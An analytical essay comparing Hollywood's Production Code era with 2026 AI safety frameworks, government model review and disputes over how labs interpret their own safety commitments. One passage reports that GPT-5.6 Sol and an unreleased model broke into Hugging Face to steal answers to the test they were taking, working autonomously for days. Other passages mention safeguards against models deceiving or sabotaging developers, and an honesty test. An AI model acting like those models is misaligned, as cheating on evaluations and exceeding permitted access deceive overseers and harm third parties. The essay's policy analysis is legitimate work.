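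An independent producer who wanted his films shown in the best theatres had to satisfy an office owned by his largest competitors. The agent Al Rosen, who took over the film project *The Mad Dog of Europe*, accused the association of interfering with his attempts to make it. In 1946 Howard Hughes sued the association when it withdrew the seal from his western *The Outlaw* over the film's advertising. He claimed the big companies were using the Code to restrain trade, but a federal judge refused him an injunction.

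The evidence that Breen treated independents more harshly is weak. Goldwyn got *These Three* approved, and David O. Selznick won his appeal over *Gone with the Wind*. Both were rich and well connected, and the big theatres wanted their films. A small producer might get the same letter from Breen but find it much harder to pay for another day of filming.

The big studios could have kept rivals out without the Code, because they owned the theatres and decided what to book, but the seal gave them a respectable reason to refuse a film. Having that reason was probably a welcome side effect of the system more than its purpose.

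### Washington's review of AI models

American officials had mostly opposed regulating AI until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability alarmed them. The next month the White House prepared an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. It cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement in practice and help China catch up.

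Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the last hours, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). But Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order.

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the company releases it to other "trusted partners". The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

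Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The timing strongly suggests that the industry's objections shortened the review, though no public document explains why the White House chose 30 days. The 90-day window would have had a drawback. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a three-month period in which companies released six models, and doubt that the government's testers could have kept up. They still think the 90-day version would have been worth having.

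Officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline and declined to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports. What outsiders know comes mostly from people at the briefings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a risk to national security, but does not clearly define either condition.
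- It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
- It limits the company's own staff's access to a model during the review.
- Officials from several agencies conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

Smaller developers complained that they could not read rules their largest competitors had seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) found that these developers disagreed about whether leaving out open models helped or hurt them. Open models avoid a delay, but customers may prefer a closed model that the government has already examined. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of its previews.

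In September, 28 groups from left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". The groups accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. This seems right, since a published hacking test would help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, but that is not a reason to withhold the definitions or the procedure. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* about it.

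On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted outside the framework by applying export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report, apparently from Amazon, that someone could bypass a model's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also builds competing models. Transformer could not tell whether the government was acting out of concern for safety or punishing a company it disliked.

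Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is a frequent critic of Trump, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

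Sacks had warned that voluntary review would become a licence, and within weeks something like a licence existed. But the Commerce Department used export law, which it could have done even if Trump had never signed the order. Clear rules might have made the June shutdown harder to justify. Frazier and Rozenshtein had made a similar point in May, when they argued that abandoning the order would leave the terms of government access to models to be decided case by case.

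### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic would not give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

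Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her view that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. The Pentagon answered that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

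In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider continued reliance on Claude a security risk. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

Like Gyssling, the Pentagon threatened to take business away from a company whose choices it disliked, but it wanted Anthropic to permit more, whereas Gyssling had wanted Hollywood to show less. Anthropic could also fight back in court, and it kept its two restrictions at considerable cost, which its rivals could see. A company deciding whether to write a similar restriction now has to consider that its own government might treat it as a threat.

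### Researchers, graders and funders

AI companies employ most of the people who apply their safety rules, and can fire them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

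The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

OpenAI has not published its investigation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can enforce a rule against leaks for good reasons or to get rid of critics. Either way, employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, and OpenAI's new embedded evaluators depend partly on what staff are willing to say.

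Campaigners have influenced AI safety rules from the start. METR, which came up with the idea of the frameworks, now also works inside Anthropic. Breen and Quigley had a similar double role in 1934, when they helped design the reform and then presented it to the bishops for approval.

The Future of Life Institute's grades are a little like the Legion's ratings. In its summer 2026 index, seven outside reviewers scored nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ and that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. It also notes that several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry's approach to risk. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey behind the index was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Five of the nine companies had completed the survey.

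The institute's grades put much less pressure on AI companies than the Legion put on studios. A condemned film could lose ticket sales in every Catholic parish, but there is no good evidence that an AI company has lost customers over a failing grade. The institute can embarrass a company or give the company's safety staff an argument to use in meetings. Steve Bannon and more than 60 Trump allies asked the president in May to make testing mandatory. They had a better chance of forcing a change because Trump needs their supporters' votes.

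The funders and the companies also have close ties. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of AI safety work, and later joined Anthropic. These links don't show that anyone changed a grade or a framework to please a funder, and a C+ is not a flattering grade. But critics who doubt the field's independence can point to them.

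### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies influence a rule or a regulator to their own advantage. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described one common form as an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the bans because legal shops had to close. In 1934 the bishops were the Baptists, and the big studios were the closest equivalent to the bootleggers.

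In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In November 2026 he also called Dario Amodei's proposed law for frontier labs "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

If a safety review costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion and 10% of the revenue of one that brings in $100 million. A large company might therefore welcome a rule that costs it money, because the rule hurts its smaller rivals more.

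Amodei answered in 2025 that Anthropic had supported SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would gain little by harming them. The revenue threshold addresses the argument about small companies, at least for that law. It leaves open whether the largest developers would use a common rule to protect their lead over each other. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI companies have their own reasons to oppose regulation.

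In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. Karpf expects Anthropic to capture the evaluators who work in its offices. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, he argues, the good ones will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn as much, the money will have to come from people who have invested heavily in the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He argues that bank supervisors can do similar work only because the government places them in banks and can impose large fines.

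Sacks fears that the rules will be strong enough to keep competitors out, while Karpf fears that they will be too weak to restrain Anthropic. Amodei's November plan answers part of Karpf's objection because it would make the evaluators a legal requirement. METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But neither the plan nor METR's criticism addresses the problem of pay, and METR is still small and depends on Anthropic for access.

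Mistral responded to its failing grade by telling Axios that a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was itself a risk. It releases open-weight models, and it argued that customers can add the safeguards they need and independent researchers can examine the models. Mistral is right that researchers can test an open model without asking permission or letting the developer edit their report, a freedom that METR and Apollo Research don't have inside the closed labs.

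However, this scrutiny comes after release. If researchers find that an open model can help someone make a biological weapon, Mistral can't recall the copies, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Mistral could have used the overdue framework it promised at Seoul to show how an open developer would decide what is safe to release.

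## Ways around the rules

After 1934, a studio that wanted to keep a scene could work out what Joseph Breen's reviewers were able to check, change that, and leave in most of what would sell tickets, all without defying Breen. AI companies have had much less time to learn such methods, but critics have already accused several of them of interpreting their safety frameworks to suit a product.

### Getting a film past the reviewers

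The most common method was to imply what a film could not show. When Warner Bros. was preparing *The Maltese Falcon* in 1941, Breen objected that the script made Joel Cairo, one of the crooks, recognisably gay, and singled out his perfume and high-pitched voice. In the finished film, the detective Sam Spade's secretary hands him Cairo's visiting card, Spade sniffs it, and she says "Gardenia". The director, John Huston, also kept the novel's word for the gang's young gunman, "gunsel", which was slang for a boy kept by an older man but sounds like a word for someone with a gun.

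The Code banned even an "inference" of homosexuality, so both details broke it on a strict reading. But a reviewer needed something definite to object to, and a scented card was easy to defend. The studio removed the open description and left the audience to infer what it had said, as it did a year later with the dissolve in *Casablanca*.

A studio could also keep the vice and change the ending, since the Code let a film show wrongdoing that it also punished. *Baby Face* (1933) was made before the seal existed, but it shows the method well because the uncensored version survives. Barbara Stanwyck plays Lily, who leaves a speakeasy in a steel town and sleeps her way up through a New York bank. After New York's censors rejected the film, Warner Bros. revised it. The studio replaced an old cobbler's advice that Lily use men to get what she wants with a dubbed speech about the right and wrong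 ways to succeed. It also added a scene in which the bank's directors report that Lily and her husband have given up their fortune and gone back to the steel town.

Lily's rise through the bank stayed in the film with some cuts, and Warner Bros. still advertised that she "had it and made it pay". A reviewer could confirm that she finished the film poor, but could not check whether the audience cared. The studio was still using this method in 1956, when it filmed the play *The Bad Seed* and had lightning kill the murderous little girl who survives on stage.

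Some writers put in material for the reviewers to remove. Mae West, who wrote much of her own dialogue, said decades later that she had written scenes too rough for her ever to use, and that the censors cut those and left what she wanted. Her *Belle of the Nineties* went before Breen in 1934, just as enforcement tightened, and Paramount had to change its title from *It Ain't No Sin* and add a wedding. It is hard to say how much decoys helped that film, because West liked a good story and may have exaggerated, and we can't tell from a script which lines its writer hoped to lose. The method is plausible, though, because a reviewer who has obtained ten cuts feels that he has done his job, and a writer can add extra lines for him to cut.

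Exploitation distributors presented their films as educational. *Reefer Madness* (1936), first called *Tell Your Children*, begins with a written warning about marijuana and a school principal lecturing parents. Dwain Esper, an exploitation distributor, bought the film and by most accounts added racier shots. He didn't need a Code seal, so the lecture was for local censors and the police, who were more likely to tolerate a film with a serious purpose. Esper could show them a stated purpose on screen without changing what the audience had paid to see.

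The PCA had reason to be wary of that defence but sometimes accepted it from a large studio. The Code excluded venereal disease as a subject, yet the office approved *Dr. Ehrlich's Magic Bullet* (1940), a Warner Bros. film about the scientist who developed a treatment for syphilis. A formal exception for serious films would have been sensible, but it would also have encouraged exploitation distributors to cast an actor as a doctor to make their films look serious.

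### Films released under another name

By the late 1950s the big studios had found a way around the Code that required no change to the film. Columbia had agreed with the association not to distribute any film without a seal, but the agreement did not mention companies that Columbia owned. In 1956 it acquired Kingsley-International, a small New York importer of foreign films, and used it to release *And God Created Woman*, the French film that made Brigitte Bardot famous in the United States. The film cost about $300,000 and took in around $12 million in American theatres, by one estimate. In 1958 United Artists bought a similar importer, Lopert Films, and over the next ten years the other big studios also moved into foreign art films.

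A subsidiary could also protect a studio's reputation. In 1964 the PCA gave a seal to Billy Wilder's comedy *Kiss Me, Stupid*, but the Legion of Decency condemned the film. United Artists released it through its subsidiary Lopert to keep its own name off it.

Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer went further with *Blow-Up* (1966), Michelangelo Antonioni's film about a London photographer who thinks he has photographed a murder. The PCA refused the film a seal because of its nudity and sex scenes. The studio had financed the film and released it that December as "Premier Productions", a name it had created for the purpose. Kingsley had an importing business before Columbia bought it, but Premier was little more than a name, and everyone in the industry knew the film was MGM's. *Blow-Up* cost $1.8 million and reportedly took about $20 million.

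In both cases the agreement covered the name of the distributor, so the studio changed the name.

### Whether evasion was part of the bargain

Edward Dmytryk, who directed *Crossfire*, thought the Code had "a very good effect because it made us think". He said directors had to be devious to get a forbidden idea across, and that the result was usually "much better than if we had done it straight".

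Dmytryk may well be right about individual scenes. Huston's scented card is funnier than a plain description of Cairo would have been. But he was remembering problems that good directors had solved. *The Mad Dog of Europe* was never made, and no clever staging could restore the gay victim whom the studio had written out of Dmytryk's own *Crossfire*. His argument is also about whether the films were good, not whether the Code did what its supporters wanted.

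Those supporters wanted different things. Father Lord wanted to keep the audience's sympathy away from sin, and by that standard even the revised version of *Baby Face* defeated the Code. The studios wanted to keep censors and boycotts away from their films, and following the letter of the rules often achieved that.

Studios and the Code's enforcers seem to have accepted from the beginning that films could imply what they couldn't show. The Code stated that "maturer minds" could take in without harm what would hurt younger people. Jason Joy had hoped for films from which sophisticated adults would draw conclusions that children missed, and Breen's staff often suggested the indirect version themselves. The changes to the early scripts of *Casablanca* did give children a different film.

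Premier Productions is much harder to defend in this way, because audiences saw the scenes that the reviewers had objected to. A fair test of a workaround is whether it reduced what the rule was meant to prevent. Hints reduced it somewhat, a new ending very little, and a new company name not at all. The same test is useful for AI, where a company that substitutes a cheaper safeguard may still have dealt with the danger, while one that relies on a label has not.

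### Model names and separate documents

A safety report covers a named model, much as the association's agreement covered a named distributor. Gallagher describes a dispute from February 2026 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which was one side of the dispute.

On 12 February Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google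 had done further safety evaluations before the launch.

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with a separate model card. Gallagher infers from the timing and the scores that Deep Think was already running on the new model, although Google said otherwise. If Gallagher is right, the public used a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to evaluations of the old one. Even if Google's account is correct, a score that more than doubled looks like a "material increase", and the public had no new evaluations.

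In both this release and the early launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, people were using a model before outsiders could read how Google had tested it, though no hidden danger is known in either case.

Gallagher also accuses Anthropic of splitting its promises between two documents. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where California could not enforce them. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it wants to keep that policy focused on the worst risks and deal with legal requirements separately.

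That is a reasonable way to organise documents, and the company had endorsed the law. But the effect is similar to what Columbia achieved with Kingsley, because the binding obligation applies to one document and the most demanding commitments are in another.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented dispute over a framework's wording began when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project complained that the release broke SB 53.

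OpenAI based its defence on a note near the end of the model's safety report, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a High rating for cyberattacks came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions.

OpenAI's reading is sensible in that a model that can break into computers but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to sabotage a company than one that can keep going for days. But OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and it admits in the same report that it had no robust tests for it and no settled threshold. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that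 internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

Some evidence in the report points the other way. OpenAI found that the model's performance in simulated attacks on computer networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. Neither finding proves that the model had reached the level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind, but without a threshold, nobody outside the company could tell what that level was.

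As a safeguard, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of similar models for five months, and it thought the results suggested that the models had a low tendency to misbehave. But it reviewed that use afterward, and it acknowledged that this would not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal use.

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, had read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the wording really was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. This is the strongest part of the complaint, because SB 53 lets a company revise its framework. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

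The critics have the better argument about the wording, since OpenAI conceded that the text could be read their way. But they have not shown that this model was dangerous without the extra safeguards. The dispute mostly shows how much a company can decide for itself. OpenAI wrote the condition, explained what it meant, chose the substitute tests and judged the results.

### Internal models and disputed thresholds

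The question of autonomy came up again five months later, with the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke in to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models had apparently worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI's own condition seemed to be met.

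Nolan also found several experts who thought the unreleased model had crossed the framework's Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that threshold either by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the model had crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but he admitted that the second test was debatable because the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not say whether the model was Critical, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

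OpenAI did rate a model Critical in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra, so it was possible for a model to meet the threshold. But in July, the people with the best evidence about whether to halt development were the ones whose work a halt would have stopped.

The escape also exposed a gap in the law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. The law defines a critical safety incident mostly by deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and the theft of an answer sheet involved none of these. There is no evidence that OpenAI kept the model internal to avoid the rules. But developers always use models internally before releasing them, and a rule that applies only after release or serious injury will miss much of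 what happens during that time.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had lobbied against the law the year before, and quoted an expert who thought stricter rules might also help OpenAI stay ahead of competitors.

xAI's case is simpler because its framework contained a number. In August 2025 the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the model was for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher replies that honesty matters more in a model that carries out tasks by itself, which seems right, since a user may not check every step. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. That may have been a real improvement or an effort to get just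 below the limit, and the score alone cannot settle which.

### The incentive not to declare

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy said that the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. One reason given for dropping this promise was that the old policy had discouraged the company from admitting that a model had reached a threshold. As Williams and Freund summarise the argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, admitting this could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to, and the public could get a misleading picture of the risk.

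Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, made the most direct statement. Gallagher quotes him, giving his own views, as describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. Outsiders can't easily check that, but he had little to gain by admitting to the pressure.

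Anthropic was more cautious in its official announcement, saying that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials ended. Anthropic also said that it could have defined easy safeguards for its higher levels, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

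The stricter a promise is, the more reason a company has not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that tests leave an even chance that a model has crossed one, and that failing to declare a real crossing would eventually cost the company 20. The expected cost of saying nothing is then 10. The company should declare if that requires safeguards costing 5, but if it requires a pause costing 100, the company does better to say nothing and ask for more tests.

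Anthropic's behaviour roughly fits this. In May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, and it was able to put them in place. The higher levels called for security standards that, as Anthropic pointed out, the research organisation RAND considered "currently not possible" to achieve. At those levels, the same uncertainty about test results that had led it to be cautious in 2025 would have been a reason for delay. A strict penalty therefore works best when someone other than the company decides whether it applies.

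### Wordings that held up better

Rules that depended on a name were the easiest to get around. The association could have written its agreement to cover any company a member controlled. Columbia would have had to submit Bardot's film, sell its subsidiary Kingsley or break the agreement openly. An AI framework can close the same gap by requiring a safety report for any model the public can use, whether the company calls it experimental, a preview or a new mode of an old model.

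A numerical limit is harder to dispute than a vague phrase, but it is easier to meet while defeating its purpose. The Code banned only "excessive and lustful kissing", but reviewers are usually said to have allowed about three seconds. In *Notorious* (1946), Alfred Hitchcock had Cary Grant and Ingrid Bergman kiss, stop to talk or nuzzle, and kiss again for more than two minutes, with no single kiss long enough to object to. xAI's 50% limit had the same weakness, but a breach was clearer than under OpenAI's wording. Anyone could see that 71.9 was more than 50, so xAI had to claim that the whole rule did not apply, which is a weaker defense than calling a phrase ambiguous.

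Broad wording can cover tricks nobody anticipated, if someone other than the product's owner interprets it. Breen could refuse a finished film because of an actor's tone, even if he had approved the script. Google's phrase "a material increase in performance" is just as broad and seems to cover Deep Think, but Google applied it itself.

One rule in the new Anthropic policy avoids some of these problems. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all the models it has released, whether or not it thinks any of them has crossed a threshold. Anyone can see whether a report is late, and the company can't avoid the duty by calling a test inconclusive. But Anthropic still writes the report and judges the risk. It also decides which of the models it uses only internally are risky enough to include, though it must include any it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

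## Why studios stopped obeying

Studios that disguised forbidden ideas still wanted the Production Code's seal of approval. But United Artists released one film without a seal in 1953 and another in 1955, and both made money. By then the big studios were giving up their theatres, state censors had lost much of their legal power, television was drawing audiences away, and foreign films were playing in American cities without seals. The Catholic boycott still had some force, but less than in 1934.

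### The studios lose their theatres

The Justice Department sued the five theatre-owning studios and three smaller companies in 1938. A settlement in 1940 let the studios keep their theatres but limited block booking to groups of five films. The studios did not fully comply, and the government reopened the case. On 3 May 1948 the Supreme Court ruled 7–1 against them in *United States v. Paramount Pictures*. Writing for the Court, Justice William O. Douglas condemned block booking, the joint ownership of theatres by supposed competitors, and deals that favoured large chains over independent theatres.

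The Court left a lower court to decide whether the studios had to give up their theatres, and all five eventually did. Paramount split from its theatre chain at the start of 1950, RKO a year later, Fox in 1952 and Warner Bros. in 1953. Loew's, the parent of Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, did not finish until 1959.

The ruling weakened the Code, although the case was about competition and the judges did not set out to do so. A theater chain that no longer belonged to a studio gained nothing by turning away a popular film to protect the studios' rules. Without block booking, it could also choose each film separately.

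### State censors lose in court

Joseph Burstyn, a New York importer of foreign films, brought the case that overturned *Mutual Film*. He was showing *The Miracle*, a short Italian film by Roberto Rossellini in which a peasant woman believes that the stranger who made her pregnant is Saint Joseph. New York's censors had licensed it. After Catholic protests, the state withdrew the licence because it considered the film "sacrilegious".

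On 26 May 1952, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Burstyn in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson*. Justice Tom Clark, who wrote the opinion, answered the Court's 1915 reasoning. He argued that newspapers also make money, so the profit motive could not deprive films of free speech protection. If films had a special power to do harm, he wrote, that might justify narrow rules, but not the almost unlimited discretion New York had given its censors.

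Censorship boards survived the ruling, and as late as 1961 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to demand to see films before theatres showed them. But distributors could now expect to win many challenges to bans. Kansas, Maryland and Ohio all banned *The Moon Is Blue* the year after the ruling, but a Maryland judge overturned that state's ban in December 1953, and the Supreme Court overturned the Kansas ban in October 1955. The Code was therefore protecting the studios from a much smaller danger than in 1930.

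### Television, foreign films and the weaker boycott

By the usual estimates, weekly attendance at American theatres fell from about 90 million in 1946 to roughly half that by the mid-1950s. The decline began before television was common, as families moved to suburbs far from the big city theatres. Fewer than one household in ten had a set in 1950, but about two-thirds did by 1955. Broadcasters kept their programmes suitable for the whole family, so a film about adultery or drugs offered adults something they could not see at home.

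The studios responded to smaller audiences by making fewer films. In the 1930s a theatre that refused a film without the Code's seal had plenty of others to show, but by the 1950s many theatre owners were short of films.

Those owners got some practice in ignoring the PCA by showing foreign films. In 1950 the office refused a seal to *Bicycle Thieves*, another of Burstyn's Italian imports, unless he cut two short scenes, including one of a boy about to urinate against a wall. Burstyn refused and showed the film uncut. Such films had smaller audiences than Hollywood's, but they showed that a respectable theatre could book an unsealed film without ruining its reputation.

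The boycott lost its force more slowly. The Legion of Decency condemned *The Moon Is Blue*, and Cardinal Francis Spellman of New York called it "an occasion of sin", yet it was one of the fifteen most successful films of its year. In 1956, however, the Church was a bigger obstacle than the Code to *Baby Doll*, a film about a child bride in Mississippi. The PCA passed it, but the Legion condemned it, Spellman denounced it from the pulpit, and some theatre owners refused to show it.

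### The Outlaw and its seal

*The Outlaw* had a seal when it opened, although popular accounts often say that Howard Hughes released it without one. According to Bright's 1946 ruling in *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc*, the PCA refused the finished film in the spring of 1941. Hughes appealed to the association's board, removed more footage and received his certificate on 23 May, on the condition that he submit all advertising for approval.

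Hughes opened the film in San Francisco in February 1943 with advertising he had not submitted. It took in $140,000 in seven weeks, a record for the city, and then he shelved it. United Artists, which did not then belong to the association, began a wider release in early 1946. The association's advertising office had approved 187 of the 202 photographs Hughes submitted, but it sent back several drawings of Jane Russell, the star, and suggested raising her blouse by a fraction of an inch. It also rejected the slogan "Exactly as it was filmed — Not a Scene Cut", which was untrue. Hughes used rejected material anyway.

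Hughes sued to stop the association from withdrawing the seal. He claimed that more than 90% of theatres refused unsealed films because they feared losing their supply of sealed ones. Judge Bright denied him an injunction, finding that Hughes had not shown a single refusal by a theatre or distributor and that many unsealed films were playing around the country. He thought that any restraint of trade in the seal system was reasonable. After the ruling, Showmen's Trade Review (1946) expected the association to expel Hughes and remove the seal if he still would not submit his advertising. The association withdrew the seal in September.

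The ruling is weak evidence about the seal's commercial value, because *The Outlaw* still had its seal and theatres had no reason yet to turn it away. The film's later earnings are better evidence. United Artists had collected $1.75 million in rentals, the distributor's share of ticket sales, by the end of 1946. In 1947, without the seal, it added only about $750,000. Hughes took control of RKO in 1948, made further cuts and got the seal back in October 1949. The reissue brought total rentals to $5.1 million, so about half of the money came after the film regained its seal.

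Most films earn less in their second year, and *The Outlaw* was famous by 1950, so the seal can't explain all of this. But the seal was evidently still worth having in 1949, because Howard Hughes, who had gone to court rather than redraw a blouse in an advertisement, was now willing to cut his film to get it.

### The first profitable defections

*The Moon Is Blue* is a comedy about a young woman who discusses sex freely with two men and sleeps with neither. The play it was based on ran for 924 performances on Broadway. In July 1951 Breen's office objected to its "light and gay treatment of the subject of illicit sex and seduction". A few cuts would not have changed that attitude. Contrary to a popular story, the office had not singled out the words "virgin" and "pregnant".

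The director, Otto Preminger, refused to make further changes. Arthur Krim and Robert Benjamin, who ran United Artists, removed the clause in his contract that required a seal. The association's board rejected their appeal. United Artists opened the film in Chicago on 22 June 1953. It planned to start with large cities, hoping that good business there would persuade theatres elsewhere to show it. Eight days later Variety reported that three national chains were willing to show the film.

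United Artists was well placed to go first because it had no theatres to protect and mainly distributed films by independent producers. The risk was also small. The English and German versions of *The Moon Is Blue* together cost less than $400,000 in cash, partly because Preminger deferred his salary. The English version took in $3.5 million in the United States and Canada.

Two years later Preminger made *The Man with the Golden Arm*, with Frank Sinatra as a drug addict. The actor John Garfield had acquired the rights to the novel in 1949, but Breen called the story unacceptable because the Code banned drug addiction as a subject, and the project stalled. Garfield died in 1952. The two attempts, six years apart, involved the same novel and the same ban, so they are about the closest thing to an experiment in this history. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the Hollywood blacklist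 was also hurting Garfield's career.

United Artists invested $1 million in Preminger's version, so the association's $25,000 fine, if collected, would have added only 2.5% to the cost. The PCA refused the seal in December 1955, and when the board upheld the refusal, the company resigned from the association. Loew's and other chains showed the film. The Legion rated it B, objectionable in part, so it escaped a full Catholic boycott.

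| Film | History of the seal | Reported American takings |
|---|---|---|
| *The Outlaw* (1943) | Granted in 1941, withdrawn in 1946, restored in 1949 | $2.5 million by the end of 1947; $5.1 million after the reissue |
| *The Moon Is Blue* (1953) | Refused in 1953, granted in 1961 | $3.5 million |
| *The French Line* (1953) | RKO opened it without one | $2.9 million |
| *The Man with the Golden Arm* (1955) | Refused in 1955, granted in 1961 | $4.1 million to $4.3 million |

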